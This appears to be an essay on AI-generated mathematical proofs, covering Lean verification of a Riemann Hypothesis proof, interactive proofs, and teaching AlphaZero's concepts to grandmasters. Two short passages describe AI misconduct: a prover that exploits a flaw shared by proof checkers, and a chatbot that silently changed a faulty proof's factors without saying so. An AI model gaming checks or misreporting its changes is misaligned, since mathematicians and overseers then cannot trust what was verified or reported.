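Peter Sarnak, another leading mathematician, has proposed a stricter test, named after AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. A prover would get no mathematical literature, only the Ramanujan conjecture as Srinivasa Ramanujan stated it in 1916, and would have to find out whether it is true. The conjecture is about the numbers 1, −24, 252, −1472, 4830 and so on, which appear in front of the powers of q when we multiply out q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴… According to the conjecture,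 the pth number lies between −2p^5.5 and 2p^5.5 for every prime p. For p = 2, the number is −24 and the limits are about ±90.5.

Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974 using theories that other mathematicians had developed over decades. Sarnak expects a prover that starts from nothing to fail, because it would have to invent such theories itself. If he is wrong, he says, mathematicians could know that important statements are true without understanding why.

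None of the results of 2026 came from a prover that started from nothing. Language models learn from human texts, and Alpöge's proof builds on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean. But Deligne would also have failed the test of starting from nothing, as would anyone else without books or colleagues. A machine that passed would have done alone what took human mathematicians many generations. That would be impressive, but it would not by itself make the machine different in kind from human civilization.

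### How a program checks a proof that nobody has read

A proof checker doesn't need to understand the subject. In the three-line proof about Maria, it only checks that the premises have the forms "X or Y" and "not X" and that the conclusion is the same Y. It checks a long proof by repeating such comparisons, whether a person or an AI model wrote the lines. A model can try thousands of wrong arguments before it finds a correct one, because the checker rejects every wrong one.

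In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this work. The software that helps people write proofs is much larger and may contain errors, but these do no harm as long as the kernel checks the finished proof. Specialists took further precautions with the Riemann proof, which Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
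2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and all obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology repeated the checks on all 175,187 files. He found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. One of these axioms is a version of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use without hesitation.

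Claude proved the hypothesis from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, using rules that fit into a small program. It needed no new axiom or rule of inference, which is the most telling fact about the proof for the idea of an advanced logic. Its advantage must have come from better search, wider knowledge of existing mathematics, or perhaps new concepts that people have yet to extract from the code.

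### What people still have to trust

A checker can contain errors. Using several helps as long as their faults are unrelated, but a flaw in the logic they share would affect them all, and an AI system that searches for anything a checker will accept might find it. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the specialists' explanation that two of the checkers for the Riemann proof come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent logic cannot provide such a guarantee for itself, so somebody who doubts set theory may still doubt the guarantee.

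People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. Lean defines subtraction for natural numbers so that 3 − 5 is 0. This makes "n − (n + 1) = 0" a theorem for every natural number n, but anyone who overlooks the definition may think it is a mistake. The Riemann Hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, so specialists could carefully examine those lines and the definitions behind them, even though nobody could read the 17 million lines of proof.

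A problem's statement can fail to capture the intended question even when no Lean code is involved. In January 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an AI system that had attempted 700 of Erdős's problems listed as open in a public database. Experts graded 200 of its proposed solutions. They judged 137 wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 problems turned out to have solutions in the existing literature, which left five solutions that appeared to be new.

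A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written argument beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which at x = 0 gives −1 instead of 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

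Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. For example, to control a certain function and its first m derivatives, the written version uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5. This doesn't show that the written proof is wrong, and they don't claim that it is. But someone who reads the 166 pages to understand the theorem may be following steps that no program has checked.

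### Questioning a more powerful mind

A proof checker has to go through the whole proof, which may be too long even for a computer. In an interactive proof, such as the test with the two coloured balls, the checker instead asks a more powerful mind unpredictable questions. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found interactive proofs for claims about truth tables.

Suppose a machine outputs a count of the rows in a huge truth table that make a certain statement true. A small table can show how we test that count. "H or O" is true on three of its four rows. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula h + o − ho gives the truth value on each row, and these values add up to 3. The method depends on the fact that the formula also has a value for other numbers, such as h = 7 and o = 4.

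1. The machine claims that the total is 3. We ask it to add the formula's values for o = 0 and o = 1 while leaving h open, and it answers h + 1. For h = 0 and h = 1 this gives 1 and 2, which add up to 3, as claimed.
2. We choose a random number for h, say 7, so that h + 1 is 8. We ask for the formula with h = 7, and the machine answers 7 − 6o. For o = 0 and o = 1 this gives 7 and 1, which add up to 8, as they should.
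3. We choose a random number for o, say 4, so that 7 − 6o is −17. Now we work out the original formula ourselves for h = 7 and o = 4. It gives 7 + 4 − 28 = −17, so we accept the claim.

Suppose the machine had falsely claimed that the total is 4. To pass the first step, it would have to give a wrong answer, such as 2h + 1, which equals the right answer, h + 1, only when h is 0. If we choose h at random from a million numbers, the chance of picking 0 and missing the error is one in a million. If we pick 7, the machine would have to justify a total of 15 when the true one is 8. It would then need to give another wrong answer in the second step, and our own calculation at the end would almost certainly expose it.

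A statement with a hundred letters needs a hundred rounds, and a wrong answer from the machine may be a curve that crosses the correct one at several points. Choosing from a larger range of numbers makes us less likely to pick one of those points. We do a few thousand small calculations instead of filling in 10³⁰ rows, and we don't have to trust the machine as long as it can't predict our choices.

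The method also works when the total is zero, which means no row makes the statement true. A machine could in principle use it to convince us of the result about Pythagorean triples without the 200-terabyte proof, but with known methods this would take far more computing than the original search.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess provides some evidence on whether people can also learn to understand what a machine has discovered. AlphaZero plays much better than any human and was trained without human games. In a study first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

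AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists. They compared positions reached by the moves AlphaZero prefers with positions reached by moves it considers and rejects, and searched for a direction that separates the two groups. They kept a concept only if it was new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it matched AlphaZero's games better than those of strong human players, and as teachable if another network chose better moves after training on a few positions that illustrated it.

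Each grandmaster first looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated some of these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. The researchers had no names for the concepts and taught them only through examples. All four grandmasters did better in the final round than in the first.

So human players could learn at least some of what AlphaZero discovered once somebody had selected good examples. But the study had only four players, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so part of the improvement may have come from practice. The second filter removed concepts that even another network could not easily learn, so the study can't show whether AlphaZero has ideas that no human could learn. The players' better moves also suggest that they grasped an idea intuitively, which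 is different from being able to state it.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider the concepts that such a study would leave out. They point out that researchers could locate a concept in a language model, strengthen or weaken it and measure the effects without being able to say what it means. They also argue that an idealized model's internal states can be divided up in more ways than there are finite descriptions, so most of these distinctions have no description in any human language. This is true but has little bearing on real models, because any distinction a real model makes has at least one finite description, the program that computes it, although this may be far too long to help anyone. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether models use concepts that people cannot express.

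### Will proofs become unreadable?

Gamburd expects AI systems to produce proofs before long that no human could follow in a lifetime, because developers reward a system when the checker accepts its proof, whether or not people can read it. He grants that mathematicians have always relied on results they have not checked, but in the past they could have asked someone to explain them. His example of a proof that people can still share is Buckmaster's earlier work with Alpöge, whose main ideas Buckmaster explained to the mathematician Terence Tao in half an hour on the telephone. Gamburd thinks the turning point would be the day mathematicians accept and build on a theorem that nobody can explain.

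Long proofs have often become simpler. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took more than 500 pages to argue that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Few mathematicians studied his proof, which also had a gap. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, and within two years Bernd Dahn had rewritten its output as a proof that people could follow.

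Other proofs have stayed long. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the nearly 2,000 arrangements in the four-colour proof to 633, but they still needed a computer to check them. The classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up some 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers. Mathematicians have been working for decades on a simpler version, which will still run to several thousand pages. Most of these cases are also weak evidence about machine discoveries, because the people who wrote the long proofs understood their own parts and could tell others where to look for a shorter proof.

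The first signs from 2026 are mixed. People posted simpler versions of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within weeks. The Riemann proof is much larger. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, released a draft explanation of its methods within two days, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, expects the path to full human understanding to be "arduous" (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 4 December 2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, and the institute linked that acceptance to understanding in the same update. So at least one authority does not yet treat a certificate as enough.

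Developers could also reward systems for short proofs, or for explanations that let readers solve related problems. Readers can ask a model to divide its proof into lemmas and explain each one, while a checker confirms the lemmas are correct. This may make many unreadable proofs readable, but it cannot help with a theorem that has no short proof from the accepted axioms, like Boolos's inference about the dominoes when we allow only first-order steps. In such cases, people would need a new principle that shortens the proof, and a reason to believe it.
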